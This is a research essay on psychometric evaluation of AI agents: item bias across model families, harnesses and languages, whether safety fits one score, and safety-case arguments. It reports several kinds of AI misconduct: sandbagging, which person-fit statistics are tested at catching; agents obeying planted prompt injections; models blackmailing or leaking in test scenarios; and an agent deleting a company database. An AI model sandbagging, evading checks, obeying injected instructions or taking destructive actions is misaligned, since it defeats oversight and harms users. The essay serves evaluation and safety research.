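DIF is also relative to the rest of the test. If one developer's agents had the same disadvantage in log odds on every item, the analysis would show lower ability and no DIF. A DIF analysis of a safety test could therefore flag no items even if one developer's agents broke rules more often in every scenario.

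### Grouping by family, training, harness or language

The simplest solution is to group agents by something other than ability, such as model family, training method, harness or the language users write in. Researchers can then match agents on their benchmark scores as usual, provided the groups overlap in ability.

A DIF analysis by family would show which tasks are unusually hard for one developer's agents. It could test, task by task, whether family matters as much as it seemed to in *Guardian Agent Bench*, where omitted calls were more closely related to a model's developer than to its score. A company choosing between two agents with equal pass rates could check whether the tasks that are unusually hard for one of them involve deletions or payments. But this analysis can't show whether failures become more harmful as agents improve, because it holds ability constant.

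Family may also be the wrong way to group agents. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests using statistical models to find groups from the responses themselves, by identifying subpopulations in which the items behave consistently. Researchers can then check what the members of each group have in common, such as an architecture. This would be useful for agents because developers rarely publish enough about training to group agents by training method, but it would need many more agents than most benchmarks have.

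### Matching on safety and grouping by capability

Researchers can still use weak and strong agents as the groups if they match the agents on a different scale. For example, they could group agents by their score on a capability benchmark and match them on their overall score across a separate set of safety scenarios.

The BACKDROP results suggest what this might find, since strong agents lost most to requests from people with no authority over the task and weak agents lost most to ambiguous errors. Suppose a safety test contains equal numbers of both kinds of scenario:

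| | Strong agents pass | Weak agents pass |
|---|---|---|
| Requests without authority | 50% | 80% |
| Ambiguous errors | 90% | 60% |
| Whole test | 70% | 70% |

These invented groups have the same safety score but different weaknesses. A company whose agent reads a crowded inbox would be safer with the weak agents, while a company whose services often return errors would be safer with the strong ones. Of the possible designs, this one is closest to the original claim because it tests whether a safety score means the same thing for agents of different capability.

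The results of a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis would depend on how researchers measure safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that eight safety benchmarks measured three separate factors. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations of about −0.7. If researchers matched models on the average of the two scores, they could pair a model that refuses almost everything with one that refuses almost nothing, and then find DIF on nearly every item.

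The items used for matching also have to be free of DIF, or the matching will be wrong. *Analytic Selection of a Valid Subtest for DIF Analysis* examined a tool that chooses such items automatically, and found that it chose poorly on data in which some items favoured the less able group. This is worrying for safety research, where some scenarios probably favour weaker agents.

### Items that get harder as agents improve

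A third approach needs no groups. A researcher can test whether the chance of passing an item starts to fall at high ability, by adding a squared term to the logistic regression:

log odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂θ²

If β₂ is negative, the curve rises to a peak and then bends downward. With β₀ = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = −0.5, the peak is at an ability of 1:

| Ability θ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
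| Chance of passing | 38% | 73% | 82% | 73% | 38% |

The researcher should estimate ability from the other items, so that failing this one doesn't lower the ability used to predict it.

This is the most direct test of whether greater capability brings new failures. If failing a task means losing data, replacing an agent at the peak success rate for that task with a more capable one raises the expected harm on it, even though overall accuracy goes up. A company could keep the older agent for those tasks, or have someone approve the newer agent's actions.

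A downward bend can also come from a bad grader. Several cases like Claude Opus 4.5's flight-booking item would bend the curve just as a real weakness would, and someone has to read the strongest agents' failed runs to tell which caused it. The bend also depends on the few agents at the top of the scale, so a quirk shared by two or three models from one developer could create it.

### Model families on question benchmarks

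The most thorough DIF study of language models, *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), groups them by family. Zheng and Yang used thousands of open models' published answers to the questions in five benchmarks. They sorted the models by name into five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral (including Mixtral).

A single ability score might leave real differences between families unexplained, so Zheng and Yang described each model by between 8 and 128 ability dimensions, depending on the benchmark. They chose the number based on how well it predicted held-out answers, without using the family names. Then they estimated how much easier or harder each item was for each family after accounting for these abilities. An item's DIF was the gap between the family for which it was easiest and the one for which it was hardest,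 by this estimate.

Next, they kept the half of the items with the least DIF, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again. To avoid circularity, they chose the items using models from one half of the publishers and ranked models from the other half. They looked especially at near-tied pairs of models, which came from different families and publishers and had original scores within one percentage point of each other. As a control, they repeated the ranking with 1,000 random subsets of items of the same size and mix.

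| Benchmark | Rank correlation with the full benchmark | Near-tied pairs reversed, low-DIF items | Near-tied pairs reversed, random items | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.92 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.92 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 0.93 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.95 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 0.90 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

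Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed order when scored on the low-DIF items. Near-tied pairs changed order much more often on four of the five benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the original order of a near-tied pair predicted its order on the low-DIF items little better than chance. A half-point lead on such a benchmark is therefore little reason for a developer to call its model better than a rival's.

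Part of this effect is unrelated to model family. When Zheng and Yang compared near-tied models from the same family, the low-DIF items still reversed about ten percentage points more pairs than random items did. The gap was another 7 to 18 points larger for pairs from different families. Choosing items by DIF apparently changes the benchmark in other ways too, although matching the random subsets on how well they separate models removed only a little of the effect.

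When Zheng and Yang switched to the low-DIF items, each family gained on at least one benchmark and lost on at least one other. The two halves of the publishers gave similar results, so the DIF wasn't just noise. Of the fifth of items with the most DIF in one half, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The same was true of WinoGrande, so a benchmark can have repeatable DIF without any unusual effect on its rankings.

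### The same questions in different languages

The groups can also be languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 language models the same questions in translation. They used MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, in 11 languages and a version of MMLU in seven.

Here every model answers in every language, so the models don't differ between groups. But models are generally worse in some languages, and Dhar and colleagues note that matching on ability is ill-defined when language itself affects performance. For anchors, they therefore used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages. They treat any general shift in the anchors' difficulty as the language being harder, and an item has DIF if its difficulty shifts significantly more or less than the anchors' does.

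On average, 48% of the tested MGSM items and 32% of the tested MMLU items had significant DIF relative to English. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%. The average shift in difficulty was 1.14 points on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. In a Rasch model, these shifts correspond to 2.7 and 3.5 on the testing industry's index, well into the large range. Estimation error probably inflates both averages a little.

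School tests have far less DIF. In Maeda and Lu's data on about 42,000 American school test questions, only 6% had an index of at least 1 in absolute value between girls and boys. Test developers wrote those questions to avoid such differences and removed some of the worst after field tests. The comparison is loose because the groups are very different, but it suggests that benchmark developers could do much more to check their translations.

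The result means that an English benchmark may misidentify which tasks an agent will fail when a company deploys it abroad. The company can plan for a general drop in accuracy more easily than for particular tasks becoming much harder while others stay the same. However, Dhar and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may handle translated questions more evenly. The result also depends on their choice of anchors, because if translation had made the anchors harder, they would have counted that as part of the general difficulty of the language.

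### A second ability or a faulty item

The main objection to these findings is that apparent DIF may be a real difference in ability. On MMLU, a model that is good at law could have the same score as one that is good at chemistry. A DIF analysis matching them on score would flag the law questions as favouring the first and the chemistry questions as favouring the second, though nothing is wrong with either set. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes how one ability can compensate for another, as when someone recognises a friend by voice because the face is hidden. Two agents may do equally well on most tasks by using different methods, and differ only when a task rules out one of the methods.

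School tests provide some support for this objection. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of questions, then looked at which words affected the predictions. Many of these words belonged to minor topics that the test was meant to cover, so removing the questions that contained them would have made the test worse.

Zheng and Yang partly answer the objection by using many ability dimensions. They can't be sure that they have removed every difference in ability, and the size of the effect depends on the method. When they estimated ability another way, the excess reversals on the four affected benchmarks fell to between 7.5 and 23 percentage points. Adjusting for 128 dimensions can also hide a risk. If a family has a real weakness that affects many items, one of the dimensions may absorb it, and the analysis then won't count it as DIF.

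Nobody has explained the remaining differences. Zheng and Yang paired 250 items that had stable, high DIF with similar items that didn't, and had two language models label each item's content without knowing which set it came from. None of the ten yes-or-no features they tested reliably separated the two sets. For example, the share of items labelled as involving space or time differed between the sets by 9.6 percentage points according to one model and 0.8 according to the other. The models' labels had not been checked against those of human experts, and the models may have missed subtler patterns.

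An exam board needs to distinguish a second ability from a faulty item to decide whether to delete the item. The distinction matters less to someone assessing risk, because an agent that can't handle refunds will cause trouble with refunds whether psychometricians call the cause DIF or a second ability. It still helps predict other failures, because a missing ability should cause failures on other tasks that need it, while a quirk of one item's wording probably won't.

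### Evidence from agent tasks

Both studies used question benchmarks, in which a model gives one answer and changes nothing in the world. The nearest equivalent for agents comes from Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They analysed nearly 30,000 runs on nine agent benchmarks, covering 54 models (counting different reasoning settings separately) and 13 harnesses. For each benchmark, they fitted an extended Rasch model:

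log odds of a pass = baseline + task + model + harness + (task × model) + (task × harness) + (model × harness)

The task × harness term is uniform DIF by harness, meaning how much easier or harder a task becomes in one harness after accounting for the harness's general effect. Hardy and colleagues estimated the typical size of these terms instead of testing each task. Across all nine benchmarks combined, they estimated an 84% probability that tasks vary more between harnesses than between models. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, particularly because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses.

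A new harness can therefore change which tasks an agent completes without changing its score much. A company that switches harnesses should rerun the tasks where failure would do the most harm, even if the overall pass rate stays the same.

The harness can also change which model looks best. Hardy and colleagues measured how well two harnesses agree on the ranking of models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates ran from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. The Online-Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.00 to 0.58). Adding more tasks wouldn't solve this, because every new task would run in the same few harnesses.

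Most other comparisons of harnesses report only differences in scores. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), xAI's Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified in xAI's own harness than in the public harness SWE-agent. This difference doesn't show whether the gain was spread evenly over the tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a little more detail for three models on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o passed 40% of them in its worst harness and 67% in its best. In the best harness, it passed six tasks it had failed in the worst, but failed two it had passed. Those two failures might be a sign of DIF, but with one attempt per task they could easily be bad luck.

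Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that adding a model's ability to a harness's ability predicts results about as well as estimating a separate ability for each model-harness pair. This doesn't rule out DIF by harness, because both methods assume that a task is equally difficult in every harness.

A proper DIF study would need far more agents. Suppose a task has a pass rate of about 50% and is one point harder for one developer's models than for another's. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 63 models from each developer, with one run each, and more if the study corrected for testing hundreds of tasks at once. Hardy and colleagues' nine benchmarks each had at most 34 models from all developers combined. Jiang and colleagues' warning that estimates are unreliable with few models is even more serious here, because a DIF study divides the models into groups.

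Researchers could reduce the problem by testing types of task instead of single tasks, such as all the tasks in which an agent might delete something. They would also need results for every item, labeled with the model and harness. This is another reason for the public archives that *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes.

A company choosing between two particular agents has an easier problem, because it doesn't need to know about the other agents in their families. It could run each agent about 60 times on the few tasks where failure would be most harmful and compare the results.

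## Whether safety can be summed up in one score

A single index summarises agents' results on capability benchmarks quite well. Safety is harder to reduce to one number, because some safety benchmarks reward opposite behaviours and others give high scores to agents that are too weak to do harm.

### The case for one number

Models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on the rest. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 96 model configurations (a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79% of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar share of variance, 75%, for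 156 models on ten benchmarks.

The research organisation Epoch AI has used this pattern to build the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the two-parameter formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items, so each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Models tested on different benchmarks can therefore be placed on one scale. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult but has a steep slope.

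The index fits the data well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted an earlier version to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That version explained 81% of the variation, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also closely tracked the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. Of the twelve benchmarks, the four that test professional work and tool use are the closest to what agents do. Zhu found that a plain average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in scores on these four.

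More capable models often score as safer. The most accurate agents in Rabanser and colleagues' tests broke far fewer rules than the least accurate, and the strongest agents on WORLDBENCH changed far fewer unrelated files than the weakest. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer over long tasks, also found that more capable models tended to be safer. It excluded runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so incompetence doesn't explain that result. If safety always rose with capability, a company could pick the most capable agent and ignore separate safety scores.

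### What the capability index leaves out

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. A 2026 model beats a 2024 model at almost everything, which raises all the correlations. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval for the drop includes zero. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives the same warning about its median correlation of 0.73. Companies usually choose between models released within a few months of each other, and a general index is less informative for that choice.

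Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also describes a second, borderline significant component beyond the general factor. Anthropic's Claude models score high on this component, doing better on agent tasks than their general level predicts, and worse on vision and mathematics. Epoch AI suggests that the general factor may exist because one underlying ability drives performance on every task, or because developers work on many unrelated abilities at once to meet customer demand. The second component is weak evidence for the latter explanation. If that explanation is right, safety will improve along with capability only when developers also work on safety.

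In some recent tests, more capable models were not much safer. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test built on human rights scenarios, rates models separately for capability and for avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol led on capability by a wide margin but was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, which scored more than a point lower on capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their standing on a popular capability leaderboard.

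### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Even if safety doesn't follow capability, there could still be a general safety factor that one score would capture. To look for one, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, put more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks to 192 language models and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to look for a few unobserved quantities that could reproduce the correlations between the benchmarks.

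| Number of factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | Poor (error of 0.32, where 0.06 or less counts as close) |
| Two | 69% | Below the usual standard (index of 0.88, where 0.95 is acceptable) |
| Three | 77% | Acceptable on the same index (0.97) |

A single factor explains much less of the variation in scores on safety benchmarks than on capability benchmarks, though the methods differ somewhat. The fact that one safety benchmark rewards the opposite behaviour to the others doesn't fully explain this, because factor analysis can give that benchmark a negative weight.

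Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness are almost uncorrelated (0.01), so a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests barely predicts whether it repeats common falsehoods. Strictness and contextual harm are more strongly correlated (0.65).

The factors' names are less certain than the numbers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as unvalidated summaries, and one grouping looks odd. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, which is meant to test whether models refuse harmful requests. The number of factors is also open to dispute, since some criteria favour two, but every criterion they used rejects a single factor.

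### How an average can reward refusing everything

Five of the eight benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests. Only one, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Here is how three imaginary models would do on an unweighted average of those six:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average of the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
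| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Usually tells them apart | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 17% |

The model that refuses everything scores highest, though nobody could use it. If the two kinds of request had equal weight, the second model would come first with 80%, but the other two would tie at 50%, even though one is useless and the other is dangerous.

Another remedy is to reverse the scale of OR-Bench-Hard before averaging, so that refusing raises the score on every benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this with OR-Bench-Hard and two of the harmful-request benchmarks. The average correlation between the three rose from −0.18 to 0.78, and 25 well-chosen questions then recovered the models' ranking almost perfectly (0.96, up from 0.79). The reversed average measures strictness well, but it isn't a useful measure of safety, because a model that refuses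 everything gets the highest possible score. A statistical model can't determine how much refusal is desirable, because that depends on the use.

### Passing hard items and failing easy ones

An ordinary-looking score can also hide strange behaviour by one model. Person-fit statistics measure how probable a model's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. Take four items under the Rasch model and two models with an ability of 0:

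| Item difficulty | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 88% | 73% | 27% | 12% |
| Model A | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Model B | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Both models pass half the items, so they get the same ability estimate. The chance of A's pattern is 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88, or about 41%. The chance of B's is 0.12 × 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.12, or about 0.1%. If a pass means refusing a harmful request, B helps with requests that almost every model refuses and refuses ones that most models help with.

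Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a standard statistic called *l*z:

*l*z = (log probability of the pattern − expected log probability) ÷ standard deviation of the log probability

The expected value and standard deviation are those for a model of that ability. A scores 0.9 and B scores −4.5.

They tested whether this could expose sandbagging, which here means behaving more cautiously in a test than usual, not deliberately doing worse. They told models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The prompt applied to every question, only to the harm category where the model was weakest, or only to questions with a trigger phrase. They also worded it in three ways: a plain instruction, a persona and an incentive. They set the cut-off at −0.87, which wrongly flags 10% of 171 models that had no such prompt. The table shows how many runs the test flagged:

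| Where the model was extra cautious | Plain | Persona | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Trigger phrase only | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Every question | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Person-fit caught 80% to 100% of selective sandbagging but only 35% of uniform sandbagging. A model that is more cautious on every question looks just like an honest but stricter model, so its answers fit its estimated ability.

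To catch uniform sandbagging, an auditor needs an earlier estimate of the model's ability. Extra caution on every question raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 points, while selective caution raised it by only about 0.3. A 40-question test compared with the earlier estimate caught 84% of the uniform runs, and using both tests together caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind. But the comparison works only if the earlier estimate reflects ordinary behaviour, because a model that had been extra cautious in every test since its release would show no shift.

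If few models sandbag, most flags will be false alarms, as with judges that look for rare failures. A strange pattern can have an innocent cause, such as a developer training its model unusually hard against one category of harm. It makes sense to treat a flag only as a reason to read the model's answers.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that models following a prompt may be easier to catch than models trained to evade detection. Their item estimates also need recalibrating for future models. Each question was a single prompt with one reply, so the results don't show whether person-fit would work on agents, whose runs vary more and whose benchmarks have far fewer test-takers.

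The same data show how much a summary score leaves out. Of 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were so close in ability on every benchmark that a 40-question test couldn't tell them apart. Yet the models in these pairs typically got different verdicts on more than 1,000 of about 5,000 questions. Some of this disagreement is noise, since the same model asked twice gets different verdicts on 3% to 25% of questions, depending on the judge.

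### Which agent-safety benchmarks track capability

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for agents. R-Judge asks a model to read records of agents' runs and label each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. The researchers ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, once each, and measured capability with MMLU and with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

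The table gives rank correlations with capability. Wang and colleagues report the correlations for R-Judge. The two for InjecAgent and AgentHarm were calculated from their table of 18 models, using developers' published GPQA scores.

| Benchmark and score | Models | With MMLU | With GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, F1 (its headline score) | 20 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | 20 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
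| R-Judge, harmless runs labelled correctly | 20 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| InjecAgent, attacks resisted | 18 | – | 0.3 |
| AgentHarm, harmful work not completed | 18 | – | 0.1 |

AgentDojo isn't in the table because only five models completed it. With 18 models, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly −0.2 to 0.7 for InjecAgent and −0.4 to 0.6 for AgentHarm, so neither result rules out a substantial link with capability.

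R-Judge's headline score tracks capability most closely, perhaps because labelling a long record correctly is largely a matter of reading comprehension. It also has a flaw like the one in the average of refusal benchmarks. F1 combines the share of unsafe runs that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a share π of the runs are unsafe, a model that labels everything unsafe gets:

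F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the runs are unsafe, so labeling every run unsafe would give an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe runs from unsafe ones to some degree.

The benchmarks also rank the models differently. Mistral Large resisted 81% of InjecAgent's attacks but tied for last place on AgentHarm. Wang and colleagues don't consider this a fault, because the benchmarks test different behaviour, but it means a company can't substitute one benchmark for another. They also warn about small samples. With seven models, the correlation between AgentHarm scores and the share of harmless R-Judge runs labelled correctly was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but with 18 models it was 0.02.

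Capability also had no consistent relationship with safety outside the four benchmarks. More capable models completed more customer-service tasks (0.60) but did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 for 21 models). When Wang and colleagues extended the latter test to 40 models, the link weakened to −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.22. Models of similar capability could behave very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, while DeepSeek-V3 did so in 19%.

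AgentHarm seems to measure a real tendency. After adjusting for capability, its scores correlated at 0.72 with models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation isn't evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general.

### Too weak to do harm

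Another problem with AgentHarm's score is that it counts how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B had the safest score on AgentHarm and was the second weakest of the 18 models on GPQA. The score doesn't show whether it refused most of the tasks or tried them and failed.

The same model's score varies widely with how unusable outputs are counted. On InjecAgent, only 116 of its 300 outputs were usable. Its rate of resisting attacks is 32% if the unusable outputs are ignored, 12% if they count as successful attacks, and 74% if they count as safe.

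A model can also be rated unsafe because it is incompetent. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small models further on multiple-choice questions. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automated judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, separate inability from caution in agents that operate a phone. They collected 700 moments from real phone use at which the next action matters for safety, such as a page that asks for payment before a download. The agent can take the safe action (asking the user), take the unsafe one (paying), or do nothing useful, for instance by tapping somewhere irrelevant. These are the results for five of the eight agents, on the 684 moments that code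 could score:

| Agent | Ordinary tasks passed | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Safe share when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 62% | 10% | 28% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53% | 58% | 8% | 34% | 88% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 53% | 16% | 35% | 49% | 31% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 48% | 11% | 42% | 48% | 20% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 27% | 19% | 10% | 72% | 67% |

AutoGLM would be the second safest of the eight agents, ahead of Gemini, if safety were judged only by how rarely an agent did harm. It avoided the unsafe action 90.5% of the time but took the safe one only 19% of the time. If a more capable version acted every time, with the same ratio of safe to unsafe actions as now, its unsafe actions would rise from 10% to 33%.

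Across the eight agents, the pass rate on ordinary tasks had a correlation of 0.91 with how often an agent acted at all, but only 0.24 with how often it chose safely when it acted. Eight agents are too few to rule out a moderate link between pass rate and safe choices. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 passed about the same share of ordinary tasks, but MobileAgent took the unsafe action more than four times as often.

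In another test, Tang and colleagues took away the agents' screenshots. Unsafe actions fell from 13% to 4%, which would look like a large safety improvement on a benchmark that counted only harm. But the share of moments when the agents did nothing useful rose from 35% to 77%. The safe share of the remaining actions barely changed, from about 80% to 82%.

### Scoring willingness and competence separately

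The last column of the phone results is a simple way to measure an agent's choices separately from its competence:

safe share when acting = safe actions ÷ (safe actions + unsafe actions)

This ratio also has a weakness, because agents act at different moments. AutoGLM's 67% comes from only about 195 of the 684 decisions, probably the easier ones. On a set of 102 harder decisions, it never did anything useful, so the ratio was undefined. Evaluators should publish all three outcomes along with the ratio.

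Another approach is to measure willingness and competence in separate tests and multiply them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) does this for dangerous knowledge:

effective dangerous capability = willingness to answer dangerous questions × competence on related harmless questions

Suppose agent D attempts 90% of harmful tasks and succeeds in 10% of its attempts, while agent E attempts 20% and succeeds in 90%. D completes 9% of the harmful tasks and E completes 18%, so a benchmark that counts only completed harm would rate D as safer. If D's next version is just as willing but as competent as E, it will complete 81%. Readers could have anticipated this increase from separate scores for willingness and competence, but not from the completion score alone.

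The product is only an estimate, because an agent may be less competent at harmful tasks than at the harmless ones that stand in for them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* notes that its measure may overstate the danger in that case. That seems an acceptable error for a safety test, as long as evaluators publish both factors as well as the product.

Willingness may also need a different statistical model from competence. In ordinary item response theory, more competence is always better, but an agent can be too cautious as well as too reckless. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a model in which each situation has an ideal band for a tendency such as caution, and an agent is most likely to behave well when its caution is within that band. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes how to apply this by using system prompts to push a model towards either extreme and comparing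 its responses with each item's band. A model that refused everything would pass the items that call for a refusal and fail those that call for an answer, so its estimated caution would be high, but this would not count as high ability.

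## What safety cases assume about how a model fails

Separate scores for competence and willingness still don't tell a company whether an agent is safe enough to deploy. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, developers answer that question with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a safety case is an argument about outcomes. The developer has to explain why its test results mean that the risk is acceptable, not just list its tests or show that it followed good practice. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the explanation convinces them.

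Any such explanation makes assumptions about how the system fails. The simplest explanation, that a model isn't capable enough to do serious harm, assumes that the model would fail at harmful tasks much as weak agents fail at ordinary ones. In 2026, that assumption stopped holding for some models within a single release.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts, and sketch one for a general-purpose model:

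| Part | What it contains | In the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The level of safety claimed | Less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
| Argument | Claims that together imply the objective | The model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, because it stays below certain capability limits |
| Evidence | Support for each claim | Capability tests, expert advice on where the limits lie, and reports from outside testers |
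| Scope | The conditions under which the argument holds | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and later capability gains stay within a stated buffer |

Critics object that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Because a safety case makes its argument explicit, a reviewer can at least look for the weakest premise.

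### Four arguments and the failures they allow

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the possible arguments into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with plenty of computing power and nobody watching. A containment argument (a "control" argument in the paper) is that measures outside the model stop harm it could otherwise cause. A trustworthiness argument is that the system reliably behaves as intended, even though it could do harm. A deference argument relies on AI advisers that judge the safety of other AI systems at least as well as human decision-makers do.

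Clymer and colleagues don't discuss error profiles, but each argument implies something about them:

| Argument | Error profile it presupposes | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Harmful projects fail for lack of skill before they do damage | The system completes a task chosen as a stand-in for the harm |
| Containment | Every severe failure is of a kind that the outside measures can stop | A severe failure gets past them |
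| Trustworthiness | Failures are honest mistakes with limited consequences, in use as well as in tests | The system knowingly breaks an important rule, or behaves well only when it suspects a test |
| Deference | The advisers' errors are no worse than human ones, and the advisers don't overlook the same dangers as each other | The advisers approve a system that human experts can show to be dangerous |

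The same run can undermine one argument without affecting another. If an agent tries to steal a password and fails, the attempt is strong evidence against its trustworthiness but is consistent with an inability argument. If an agent carries out a simulated attack because its testers asked it to, the run refutes the inability argument, even though the agent did nothing untrustworthy.

For trustworthiness arguments, Clymer and colleagues worry about conditions that differ between testing and use, and about "black swans", inputs so rare that no test includes them but common enough to turn up among millions of users. Shared errors are a problem for deference arguments. When one adviser overlooks 10% of dangerous flaws, adding a second equally good adviser cuts the share missed to 1% if their errors are independent. The share stays at 10% if both overlook the same flaws, as two models from one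 developer easily could.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in the order listed as AI systems become more powerful, so the inability argument is the first to stop working.

### The inability argument

Written out, the argument has four premises, where C is whatever capability the harm requires, such as breaking into a well-secured network:

1. The harm needs capability C.
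2. The tests would reveal C if the model had it.
3. The model failed the tests.
4. Nothing added later supplies C.

If all four premises are true, the model can't cause the harm. But if each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81% if they are independent, and could be as low as 80% if they aren't. If any premise is false, this argument gives no reason to expect safety, though harm won't necessarily follow.

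### The harm needs capability C

An inability argument assumes that a model without advanced capabilities can't cause serious harm. For accidents, this is often false. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database with a single command, which any agent with the right access could have issued. The argument is more plausible for harms that need rare skills, such as designing a weapon.

Even then, a developer may set C too high. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, objected in its review of the report that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could automate all of it, and that this could contribute to the same danger. If so, showing that a model can't fully automate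 research isn't enough to rule out that danger.

The premise also depends on how well testers can identify the possible routes to harm. According to Clymer and colleagues, the testers have to be about as good at finding these routes as the users and AI systems they are worried about. This is harder to claim once models find routes their testers didn't plan.

### The tests would reveal C

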